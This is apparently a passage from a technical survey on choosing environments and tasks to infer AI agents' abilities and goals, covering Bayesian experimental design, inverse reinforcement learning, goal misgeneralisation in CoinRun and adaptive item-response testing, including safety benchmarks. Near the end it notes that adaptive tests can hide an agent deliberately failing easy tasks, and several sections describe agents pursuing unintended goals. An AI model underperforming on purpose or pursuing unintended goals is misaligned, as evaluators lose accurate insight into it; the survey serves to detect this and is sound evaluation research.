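The choice of prior also affected accuracy. The researchers restricted the prior to players who exaggerated either gains or losses and played down the other, expecting it to be closer to the three types in the test. Instead, accuracy on the best grid fell from 82% to 71%, and neutral players no longer behaved distinctively. Accuracy on the other optimised games changed by no more than two percentage points, which suggests that the most flexible game was fitted too closely to the players in the prior.

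### Planning trees

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) applied the method to unknowns about an agent's competence, namely how far ahead it plans and how much it remembers. They used Mouselab-MDP, a task psychologists designed to make planning visible. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* describes it as a graph whose nodes hide rewards and penalties. The player clicks nodes to reveal their values and then chooses a path, trying to find a good one with few clicks.

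In this version, the graph is a tree, each node has a hidden value of −4, −2, 2 or 4 points, and each click deducts one point. The simulated agents look one, two or three steps ahead. They remember either the last two values or the last five, and treat anything older as unknown. The researchers varied the depth of the tree and whether it split into two or three branches at each node.

With so few hypotheses, they could calculate each posterior exactly and needed simulation only to average over records. The results below are for agents with a memory of two values, where only the planning horizon was unknown. The tester saw ten rollouts at a time. Learning the horizon with certainty would provide 1.10 nats of information. Accuracy is how often the most probable horizon was the true one.

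| Depth | Branches per node | EIG (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.74 | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 79% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.66 | 85% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 68% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 33% |

The smallest tree was useless. Agents with different horizons behaved almost identically in it, so the tester could do no better than guess.

Dubey and colleagues emphasise that the tree with the highest EIG did not have the best accuracy. The two measures can disagree because ruling out hypotheses raises EIG, while accuracy depends only on whether the final guess is right. For example, suppose hypotheses A, B and C are equally likely. An environment that always reveals whether A is true but never separates B from C has an EIG of 0.92 bits, and the best guess is right 67% of the time. An environment that always produces a posterior of 0.75,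 0.125 and 0.125 has an EIG of only 0.52 bits, but the best guess is right 75% of the time.

However, the evidence that it happened in these trees is weak. The gap between 85% and 83% in the table amounts to two of 75 simulated datasets. The researchers report that when both horizon and memory were unknown, a tree of depth four recovered every combination, while the tree of depth five, which had the higher EIG, recovered 83%. Both figures are multiples of one sixth, after rounding, so they seem to rest on about one dataset for each of the six combinations. In a larger set of 120 datasets, the tree of depth five had the higher EIG and the higher accuracy (88% compared with 80%).

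The researchers also trained a network to replace the exact calculation. Its outputs included a posterior and a direct estimate of the information gained. The posterior identified the right combination of horizon and memory only 41% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It also underestimated the information gained, especially in the best trees, because it was less confident than the exact posterior. But the direct estimate ranked all four trees in that experiment correctly in each of five training runs. Ranking environments is evidently easier than inferring an individual agent's traits.

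However, a simple rule, ranking the four trees by size, gave the same order as the network without any simulation. Depth alone also explains most of the table above, where every tree has a higher EIG than all the shallower ones. Dubey and colleagues attribute the simple rule's success to their limited set of designs and expect the network to be more useful where no such rule exists, but their experiment does not test this. It also does not show that the network can score unfamiliar environments, because they trained and tested it on the same trees.

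The largest tree may not be the best choice if long rollouts take a lot of time or compute. For agents that looked one step ahead and remembered two values, the tree of depth five gave the most information in total, but the tree of depth three gave the most per click. The same was true for three of the other five combinations, which suggests that a tester with limited time or compute should divide EIG by the amount each rollout uses.

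### When the simulated agents are wrong

Neither experiment shows how well the method works on real agents. Each experiment used one simulator both to choose the environments and to produce the test behaviour, apart from the noise that Yang and colleagues added.

Abdulsamad and colleagues explain why EIG is especially sensitive to errors in the simulator. The tester uses the model of behaviour both to predict which records will occur and to interpret each record as evidence about the hypotheses. A wrong model can therefore make an environment look informative by predicting differences that real agents do not show, and then lead the tester to draw confident conclusions from whatever records result.

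Their remedy, maximin design, treats the choice of experiment as a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent may change how the parameters and records arise, as long as the result stays within a fixed KL divergence of the tester's model, and tries to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The tester chooses the design that does best in this worst case. A number α between 0 and 1 expresses how far the tester trusts the model, and the posterior becomes

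p(h | x, ξ) ∝ p(h) × p(x | h, ξ)^α

With α = 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule, and a lower α gives each record less weight. In the ledge level, a success raised the probability of "seeks the coin" from 0.5 to 0.82. With α = 0.5, the same success would raise it only to 0.68.

The score for each design changes too. When α is close to 1, it is approximately

EIG(ξ) − ((1 − α)/2) × Var[log(p(h | x, ξ) / p(h))]

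The variance is large when the information gained depends heavily on which record occurs. The method therefore favors experiments that are reliably informative over those that are very informative only for a few unlikely results.

The researchers tested maximin design on two standard statistical problems, using simulated data that varied more than the tester's model assumed. One was an A/B test, which divides 100 people between two versions of something to estimate how well each works. Ordinary EIG put 41 people in one group, and the typical error of the estimates was 0.106. With α at about 0.15, maximin design put everyone in the other group, and the error fell to 0.071. Most of the improvement probably came from the more cautious posterior, because another robust method that kept 39 people in the first group had an error of 0.076. With α at about 0.01, the error rose to 0.120, which is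 worse than with no protection. The tester has to choose α before seeing the data, and the method gives no way to identify the right value.

Maximin design also protects only against moderate errors in the model and does not add a missing hypothesis. If the coin-game agent is really heading for the wall at the end of the level, lowering α makes the tester less sure that the agent "goes right", but does not lead the tester to move the wall.

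Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, tackle this problem by letting the list of hypotheses grow. Their program looks for equations that describe simulated scientific systems, such as the rate of a chemical reaction. A language model proposes the forms an equation might take, which the researchers call families. Separate software fits the parameters of each family and calculates how well it explains the data. The program chooses the next experiment by its joint EIG, which is the sum of two parts:

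EIG about the family + EIG about the parameters within each family

The language model is then given how well each family has done and where its predictions were wrong, and it proposes new families. In one run, the correct family joined the list only after nine observations and eventually ranked first.

The program made more accurate final predictions than the other methods on all four sets of problems. On the two sets where the researchers compared ways of choosing experiments, joint EIG led to a lower final error than random choice or either part of joint EIG alone, although the differences on one set had become small by the end.

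In a separate test with a fixed list of equation families, fitting and comparing the equations by calculation gave 79% lower prediction error than having the language model predict the results directly. Choosing the family by calculation instead of with the language model raised the share of correct choices from 79% to 85% overall, but lowered it from 90% to 79% on one set of physics problems.

To use this approach on AI agents, the language model would have to write a simulated agent for each new hypothesis instead of a short equation. The result would still depend on whether the model proposed the right hypothesis. If the real agent's recorded behaviour is very improbable under every hypothesis on the list, that is at least a warning, and the tester should look for a new hypothesis before trusting the posterior.

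## Choosing environments that reveal an agent's goals

A hypothesis about an agent's goal can be written as a reward function, R, which assigns a number to every state, such as 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring R from behaviour. Researchers developed it mainly so that machines could learn what people want by watching them, but a tester can use the same mathematics to infer an AI agent's goal.

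### Why one environment cannot settle the goal

Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that affects behaviour in other tasks. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant added to every state lead to the same behaviour in every task, so a tester has no reason to tell them apart. Other pairs lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, so changing the environment can separate them.

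Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid and goes to the top right corner, which contains both a coin and a flag. Its goal may be the coin, the flag or the corner itself. The table shows where an agent that makes no mistakes would go under each hypothesis, and the EIG if all three are equally likely.

| Environment | Wants the coin | Wants the flag | Wants the corner | EIG |
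|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and flag both top right | Top right | Top right | Top right | 0 bits |
| Coin moved to top left | Top left | Top right | Top right | 0.92 bits |
| Coin top left, flag bottom right | Top left | Bottom right | Top right | 1.58 bits |

Adding walls can reveal an agent's goal sooner. In the second environment, an agent heading for the top right may go up two squares before it turns, and until then it looks like an agent that wants the coin. A wall along the right side of the first column, open only at the bottom, forces it to go right immediately, so its first move reveals its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) uses a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, the longest run of opening moves that plans for two different goals can share. The wall reduces it from two moves to zero.

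Calculating this measure means solving the environment once for every goal, which is slow when comparing many layouts. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu et al., 2024) trains a neural network to predict the measure from the layout and a model of the agent, then uses the network's gradients to decide which squares to block or unblock. This method reduced the measure further than earlier methods and ran faster. Revealing the goal early matters most when the tester wants to stop a rollout as soon as the goal is clear. If the tester will see the whole record anyway, the routes only need to separate at some point.

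### How many environments it takes

Amin and colleagues proved that a learner who can choose the tasks needs very few. In their model, a person has a fixed private reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and each task adds a known reward. The person then demonstrates the best behaviour for the sum of the two rewards.

The algorithm is a binary search. One state serves as an exit with a reward of zero. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the exit. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 to the person. With no added reward the person stays, so the state is worth at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 the person leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 the person stays, so it is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven tasks are enough to find the values of all states at once to within 0.01, because each demonstration shows what the person does from every starting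 point. The number of tasks grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The demonstrator must behave perfectly, keep the same private reward in every task and fully account for the added reward. The learner must be free to build any task. Adding a reward does not work on a trained network, because its policy no longer responds to rewards it does not observe. However, Amin and colleagues note that a similar proof works when the learner can change only the environment.

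When somebody else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward. For example, if the same task comes up every time, the learner can copy the behaviour perfectly and still not know the goal behind it. In this setting, Amin and colleagues could guarantee only a limit on how often the learner acts badly, roughly proportional to the square of the number of states.

### Choosing the environment where a wrong guess costs most

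Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical method for choosing the next environment. It starts from a posterior over reward functions and selects the environment ξ that achieves

max over ξ of min over π of E[V\*(R, ξ) − V(π; R, ξ)]

V(π; R, ξ) is the return that policy π earns in environment ξ if R is the true reward, and V\* is the best return any policy could earn there. E is the average over the posterior, and the quantity inside it is the loss from not knowing the goal. The inner minimum gives the policy with the smallest average loss, and the outer maximum gives the environment where that smallest loss is largest. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this objective maximin Bayesian regret.

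For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to want a coin or a gem, and reaching the one it wants earns a reward of 1. If both lie on the same square, one policy achieves both goals and the regret is 0. If they lie at opposite ends and there is time to reach only one, any policy misses the right object half the time, so the regret is 0.5. If walls enclose both objects, no policy can earn a reward, so the regret is 0. The objective therefore avoids impossible environments without a separate check.

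Regret and EIG can rank environments differently. If there is time to collect both objects, the one the agent fetches first may reveal its preference, so EIG is high. Regret is low because a wrong guess causes only a short delay. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because it avoids using demonstrations to learn details of the reward that never affect performance. Ignoring those details can be a disadvantage for a tester who wants to know the goal itself.

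Their program for small environments, ED-BIRL, repeats four steps:

1. Draw sample reward functions from the current posterior.
2. Find the environment with the highest regret. The best hedging policy is simply the best policy for the average of the samples, which shortens the calculation.
3. Watch the demonstrator there.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule, using the same formula for noisy choices as in Bayesian experimental design.

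In one test, a simulated demonstrator walked through a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, and the program could move the obstacles. After three mazes with two walks in each, the program had located all three goals and most of the lava. With a single fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so its walks did not reveal the other two. Randomly placed obstacles did little better and sometimes trapped the demonstrator. In a second maze, eight random layouts did not reveal all the goals, even after the researchers excluded layouts that blocked the demonstrator.

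The advantage over random choice was less consistent in larger simulations. These used an approximate version, ED-AIRL, which replaces the posterior with a few separate reward estimates. The researchers trained new policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in ten unseen environments, using a scale on which 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Random environments | One fixed environment |
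|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by regret clearly worked best in the maze and probably in Swimmer. The differences for the hopping and running robots were small and could be chance, and varying the environment accounted for all of the gain over a fixed one. Five rounds of ED-AIRL took half a day to a full day on one machine, and the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

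The experts in these simulations were AI agents that the researchers trained for the different environments. But a tester usually has one finished agent, which may perform badly in an unfamiliar maze for reasons unrelated to its goal.

### Questioning the designer instead of the agent

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) choose environments by expected information gain, but they query the human designer rather than the trained agent. The answers show what the designer wants, and a tester would still have to find out whether the agent had learned it.

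The designer writes a reward function for a self-driving car as a weighted sum of six features, such as progress and distance from other vehicles. The program treats these weights as evidence of what the designer truly wants, but only on the roads the designer has considered so far. It then searches for a new road where seeing the designer's revised weights should narrow down the true weights most. The designer revises the weights to suit that road, and the cycle repeats.

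He and Dragan compared picking informative roads with picking roads at random and with picking the most difficult ones, where other cars and traffic cones were closest. With simulated designers, the informative roads led to better reward functions than either alternative. Some of these roads looked easy, including a nearly empty one with two other cars where the current reward function made the car crash. Picking by difficulty kept producing similar crowded roads, which earlier revisions of the reward function had probably already dealt with.

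Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then took the designer's role. The roads chosen for information again produced the reward functions that led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the track. These roads also exposed near misses that a search for rule violations would have overlooked, because they broke none of the seven written rules. The main drawback is the amount of planning required. With 1,000 candidate weightings and 100 candidate roads, the program has to plan 100,000 drives per round.

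To adapt the method to a trained agent, a tester would replace the designer's answer with a rollout. The method would then be the Bayesian experimental design from the previous section.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

Langosco and colleagues produced the best-known demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal, and they did it without search. They trained agents on 100,000 standard CoinRun levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

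The agents picked up the coin somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible, but not necessarily because they valued it. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, suggests that agents could collect slightly more coins by being good at staying alive and not getting stuck.

To test whether an agent had learned to go right or to go to the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape.

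Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it, and higher percentages increased the effect. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

Each of these tests depended on a person first guessing which two features the agent might have confused.

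### Searching for separating levels automatically

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a way to find levels that reveal an agent's goals without guessing in advance which unintended goal it might have learned. The paper calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for some unintended goal can perform badly on the intended goal in that level. In one of the paper's games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

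Random training can miss the problem when these levels are rare. If they make up less than a fraction ε of training, an agent can ignore the cheese and still come within ε of the best possible average score. Searching for levels where the agent itself has high regret finds them, because an agent with the wrong goal scores far below what it could on them.

The researchers used this search to choose training levels. In the cheese game, agents trained on random levels went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. With every regret-based method they tried, 1% was enough to prevent this. The strongest method, which also edited the levels it had saved, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no levels were distinguishing, it worked only if its edits could create some that were, for example by moving the cheese.

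The strongest method used a maze solver to calculate the best possible return. A more widely applicable version used the highest return the agent had earned in the level. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, this version combined with editing did worse than random training. The agent rarely scored well in distinguishing levels, even by luck, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low and those levels did not stand out. A tester who relies on the agent's own record for this estimate could overlook the levels where the agent never pursues the intended goal.

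The same regret score could rank test levels for a trained agent, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this. High regret does not explain why an agent failed. To check that their agents were not simply incompetent, the researchers confirmed that they still did well in ordinary levels. They also measured how often the agents achieved the unintended goal, reaching the corner, in levels where it differed from the intended goal of reaching the cheese. Agents that missed the cheese usually reached the corner.

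### When inability looks like a different goal

Methods for inferring a goal from behaviour usually assume that the agent pursues some goal nearly optimally. But an agent that wants the coin and cannot climb to it may continue to the end of the level, just as an agent that only goes right would. It may also fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

Pairs of environments can help if one varies the abilities the agent needs and the other varies what it has reason to do. Suppose four hypotheses about the coin-game agent are equally likely. The invented figures below are its chances of getting the coin in three levels under each hypothesis.

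| Hypothesis | Coin on a ledge off the route | Coin at the end, with a ledge to climb on the way | Coin on the ground, to the left of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin, can climb | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seeks the coin, cannot climb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Goes right, can climb | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Goes right, cannot climb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After a failure in the first level, three explanations each have a probability of about 32%, and repeating that level will never distinguish between them. In the second level, the agent has a reason to climb whichever goal it has, so the result reflects its ability to climb. The third level requires no climbing, so the result reflects the agent's goal. One rollout in each of the second and third levels provides 1.06 of a possible 2 bits of information, and the hypothesis that fits both results then has a probability of 81%.

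The pair works only if each level changes one thing. An agent that has always run right may never have learned to run left, so the third level may also test ability. The tester could check this with a level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues tried a more general check, which compares how probable a record of behavior would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a "device" that reacts in fixed ways to what is in front of it. On a grid, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a route to the wrong square came from a goal-seeking agent, and only 7% for a route that wandered randomly. They constructed these routes by rule, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The check would also miss the agent that cannot climb, because running competently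 to the end of the level looks goal-directed.

Some agents also make systematic errors. Suppose an agent divides the value of a prize by one plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, it values a prize of 10 that is ten steps away (0.91) above a prize of 5 that is six steps away (0.71). Five steps later, the large prize is five steps away (1.67) and the small one is one step away (2.5), so the agent takes the small prize after setting out for the large one. A tester who assumes consistent planning could conclude that it prefers the small prize. Kasumba and colleagues therefore include this kind of impatience, and models trained on human behaviour, in their environment design, but the tester still has to know which kind of error to include.

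The assumption is even weaker for language-model agents. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural tests can identify a goal, even in principle, only if the observer sees everything, the agent maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for such agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A tester who accepts this can still use a goal as a hypothesis, as long as it predicts behaviour in new environments better than rival hypotheses do.

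## Adaptive selection from a fixed set of tasks

Choosing an informative test is simplest when the tasks already exist and the tester only wants to measure the agent's ability. Each task is one environment ξ, the environment space Ξ is a finite list, and the hypotheses are the possible values of the agent's ability, which is a single number. An algorithm picks each new task based on how the agent did on the earlier ones. Educational testers call this computerised adaptive testing. It relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from a table of which questions each test-taker answered correctly.

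### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest of these models, the Rasch model, gives the probability that an agent passes a task as

p = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability θ and difficulty b are on the same scale. An agent passes half the time when the two are equal, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is three units higher. The scale has no natural zero, so testers usually set the average ability of a reference group to 0.

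The two-parameter model is the earlier curve, σ(a(θ − b)), in which tasks differ in discrimination as well as difficulty. Estimating the extra parameter takes more data. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) compared the two-parameter model with the Rasch model on the answers of 172 language models to 22 sets of questions. The two-parameter model predicted no better, probably because there were too few language models to estimate discrimination well.

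### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely the result of a task would locate θ. Let y be 1 if the agent passes and 0 if it fails. The log probability of the result is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

In the Rasch model, p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of this expression with respect to θ simplifies to y − p. Fisher information is the variance of that slope over the possible results. Since y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise,

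I(θ) = p(1 − p)

In the two-parameter model, the slope is a(y − p), so the Fisher information is a²p(1 − p). Once the tester knows the ability roughly, the task with the most Fisher information also has approximately the highest expected information gain. Researchers also use p(1 − p) to choose training levels in unsupervised environment design.

For an agent of ability 0, a task of difficulty 0 has p = 0.5 and carries 0.25 units of information. A task of difficulty −3 has p = 0.95 and carries about 0.045 units, so one matched task provides as much information as five or six easy ones. Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 45 matched tasks or 246 easy ones.

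Doubling a task's discrimination from 1 to 2 raises its information from 0.25 to 1 if its difficulty matches the agent's ability. If the task is three units too easy, the same change lowers its information from 0.045 to 0.01, because the agent is then almost certain to pass.

### The selection loop

The tester first has to calibrate the tasks by running a group of earlier agents on all of them and estimating each task's difficulty and, if needed, discrimination. A new agent then goes through this loop:

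1. Start with a typical ability, usually θ = 0.
2. Choose the unused task with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Run the agent on it and record whether it passes.
4. Estimate θ again from all the results so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the standard error is below a set limit or the budget runs out.

Suppose the tester uses the Rasch model with a normal prior for ability (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If the agent passes a task of difficulty 0, its most probable ability rises to 0.40, so the next task should have a difficulty of about 0.4. If the agent fails this second task, the estimate drops to 0.07.

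The agent's raw pass rate in such a test is not very informative, because the algorithm keeps choosing tasks that the agent passes about half the time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) estimates the score on the full list by adding the model's predicted probability of passing each unused task to the number of observed passes, then dividing by the total number of tasks on the list.

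### Separating the choice of tasks from the scoring

Adaptive testing changes both how testers pick tasks and how they score them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of these two changes separately. It calibrated six benchmarks with the results of 102 language models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 training checkpoints each.

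The table compares plain accuracy on random questions, ability estimated from random questions, and ability estimated from adaptively chosen ones. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that targets the same capability. Fluctuation is how much the score jumped between successive points in training, relative to its overall change. Lower values are better for both measures.

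| Measure | Questions | Random, accuracy | Random, estimated ability | Adaptive, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, adaptive choice hardly improved the ranking, but it halved the fluctuation. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive sets. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error fell to a set level, one model needed about 20 questions early in its training and over 80 midway through, so any fixed test length would have been too long at some points or too short at others.

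Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random testing, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a set reliability. Their 200 test-takers were simulated, so this result does not show how many questions the method saves when real models depart from the Rasch model.

### Savings on safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applies the same method to six safety benchmarks. On those made up of harmful requests, θ represents how reliably a model responds safely, which is a disposition rather than an ability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes similar question banks for other dispositions, such as the tendency to change a correct answer under social pressure.

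Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the prompts on the other models, and checked how well a short test reproduced the held-out models' ranking on the full benchmark. They measured this by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. The table gives the shortest adaptive test they tried that reached 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where they stopped at about 3,000 prompts without reaching it.

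| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing used 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts than the full benchmark wherever it reached a correlation of 0.90. But much of that saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, 38 randomly chosen prompts gave a correlation of 0.93 with more than 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmark. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection.

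On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts. Adaptive selection was ahead only in very short tests, reaching 0.71 at 19 prompts against 0.46 for random selection. Poor calibration may be the reason. Only 19 models were left to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 questions, so many estimates must be inaccurate. An algorithm that selects for high discrimination will therefore tend to pick questions whose discrimination is overestimated.

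### An agent in production

She and Lin studied an agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test it repeatedly on 519 questions, and each full run takes about three hours. The researchers calibrated the questions on 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested each method on 287 runs from the next 24 days.

They compared adaptive testing against random questions and a fixed subset. To build the subset, they sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal bands and took one question from each. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

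| Questions | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

When the model used a single ability parameter, adaptive testing did worse than random choice in short tests and beat the fixed subset only in tests of 200 questions or more. A single number apparently describes this agent's changes poorly. A new version may get better at one kind of question and worse at another, and a test that happens to concentrate on one kind will then mispredict how the agent does on the other questions.

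### Several abilities

To measure several abilities, the tester replaces θ with a list of numbers. Each task has a matching list, α, of how much each ability matters for it, and the probability of passing, p, becomes σ(α·θ − b). The information from a task becomes a matrix, p(1 − p)ααᵀ, because a result can inform the tester about several abilities and how they combine. The tester adds up these matrices and chooses the task that most reduces the remaining uncertainty.

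For example, suppose each task requires either coding or web search, and the tester has gathered 10 units of information about coding and 1 unit about search. The value of the next task is p(1 − p) divided by the information already gathered about the ability it needs. A coding task that the agent passes half the time scores 0.25/10, or 0.025. A search task that it passes 80% of the time scores 0.16/1, or 0.16. The search task is the better choice, although a tester who assumed a single ability would pick the coding task.

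This rule, called D-optimality, treats all the abilities as worth learning. If the tester mainly wants to predict scores on certain other tasks, they can use V-optimality, which picks the task that most reduces the uncertainty in those predictions. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used V-optimality in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, with a statistical model of one general ability and three narrower ones. Their data cover 65 language models and 109,564 questions in 163 sets, on subjects ranging from coding to world religions.

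After 16 questions, the method predicted a new model's accuracy on 112 sets the model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. A short test can therefore give a rough estimate of a model's abilities, but further questions improve the estimate slowly.

Some questions in the data use 60 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) as others. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's information by its expected number of tokens. This lowered the total needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Simply choosing the questions with the fewest tokens did not work well.

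### Dependence on earlier agents

A task's difficulty and discrimination describe how earlier agents did on it, and a new agent may find different tasks hard. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as summarising and translating, which are scored from 0 to 1 rather than pass or fail. When the calibration group included models from the same families as the new ones, adaptive choice gave an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.71 for a fixed subset and 0.62 for random choice. Adaptive choice and the fixed subset were each best in four of the nine comparisons.

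When all the new models came from unfamiliar families, adaptive selection averaged 0.76 and the fixed subset averaged 0.63. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly in five comparisons but put them in roughly reverse order in two. This suggests that adaptive tests rank unfamiliar models more reliably, although the comparisons included only three models. Calibration also requires many full runs, and Balkır and colleagues calculate that adaptive testing makes up for them only after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset.

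Calibration can also become outdated, for example when a task's answer leaks into training data or developers give the agent a better tool. The task is then easier than its recorded difficulty indicates, and the algorithm gives the agent too much credit for passing. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any major change to the agent and occasionally running the full benchmark as a check. Drift was small over the four weeks they studied. A fixed subset of 200 questions had an error of 1.41 points when they calibrated it on 14 runs from a single day, and 1.40 points when they used all the data.

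*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concludes that no reduction ratio is safe for every benchmark. It also notes that random selection can remain competitive when new models are much more capable than earlier ones.

### When the hard tasks run out

Very capable agents soon reach the hardest tasks on the list. If an agent's ability is 3 and no task is harder than 0, every task provides at most 0.045 units of information under the Rasch model, and better selection cannot raise that limit. Hofmann and colleagues add that tasks no earlier model has solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the algorithm cannot rank them by difficulty.

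The ability scale can make differences among the top models look larger than the evidence supports. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models that scored 95.7% and 99.9%, or 43 and 1 unsafe responses per 1,000, were almost five units apart in estimated ability.

### Different agents see different tests

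An adaptive test gives each agent its own set of tasks, so a comparison between two agents depends on accurate calibration. Developers also cannot see whether a new version has started failing a particular task if only the old version attempted it. The algorithm must wait for each result before it chooses the next task, while the tasks in a fixed set can run in parallel. For these reasons She and Lin's team adopted the fixed subset, even though adaptive testing that estimated several abilities was more accurate.

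Adaptive selection can also hide unusual behaviour. An agent that passes hard tasks but fails very easy ones may be unwilling to do the easy ones, or may be failing on purpose. The algorithm rarely gives an able agent easy tasks, because it predicts that they will add little information. If such an agent does fail some, the model only lowers its estimate of the agent's ability.

### Generating tasks at a wanted difficulty

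A generator that could produce a task of any requested difficulty would fill the gaps in a list, supply harder tasks as agents improve, and replace tasks whose answers have leaked. Gaps mattered in Truong and colleagues' simulated tests on AIR-Bench, which reached the required reliability after 31 questions when the algorithm could choose from the whole bank, but not when it had only a small one.

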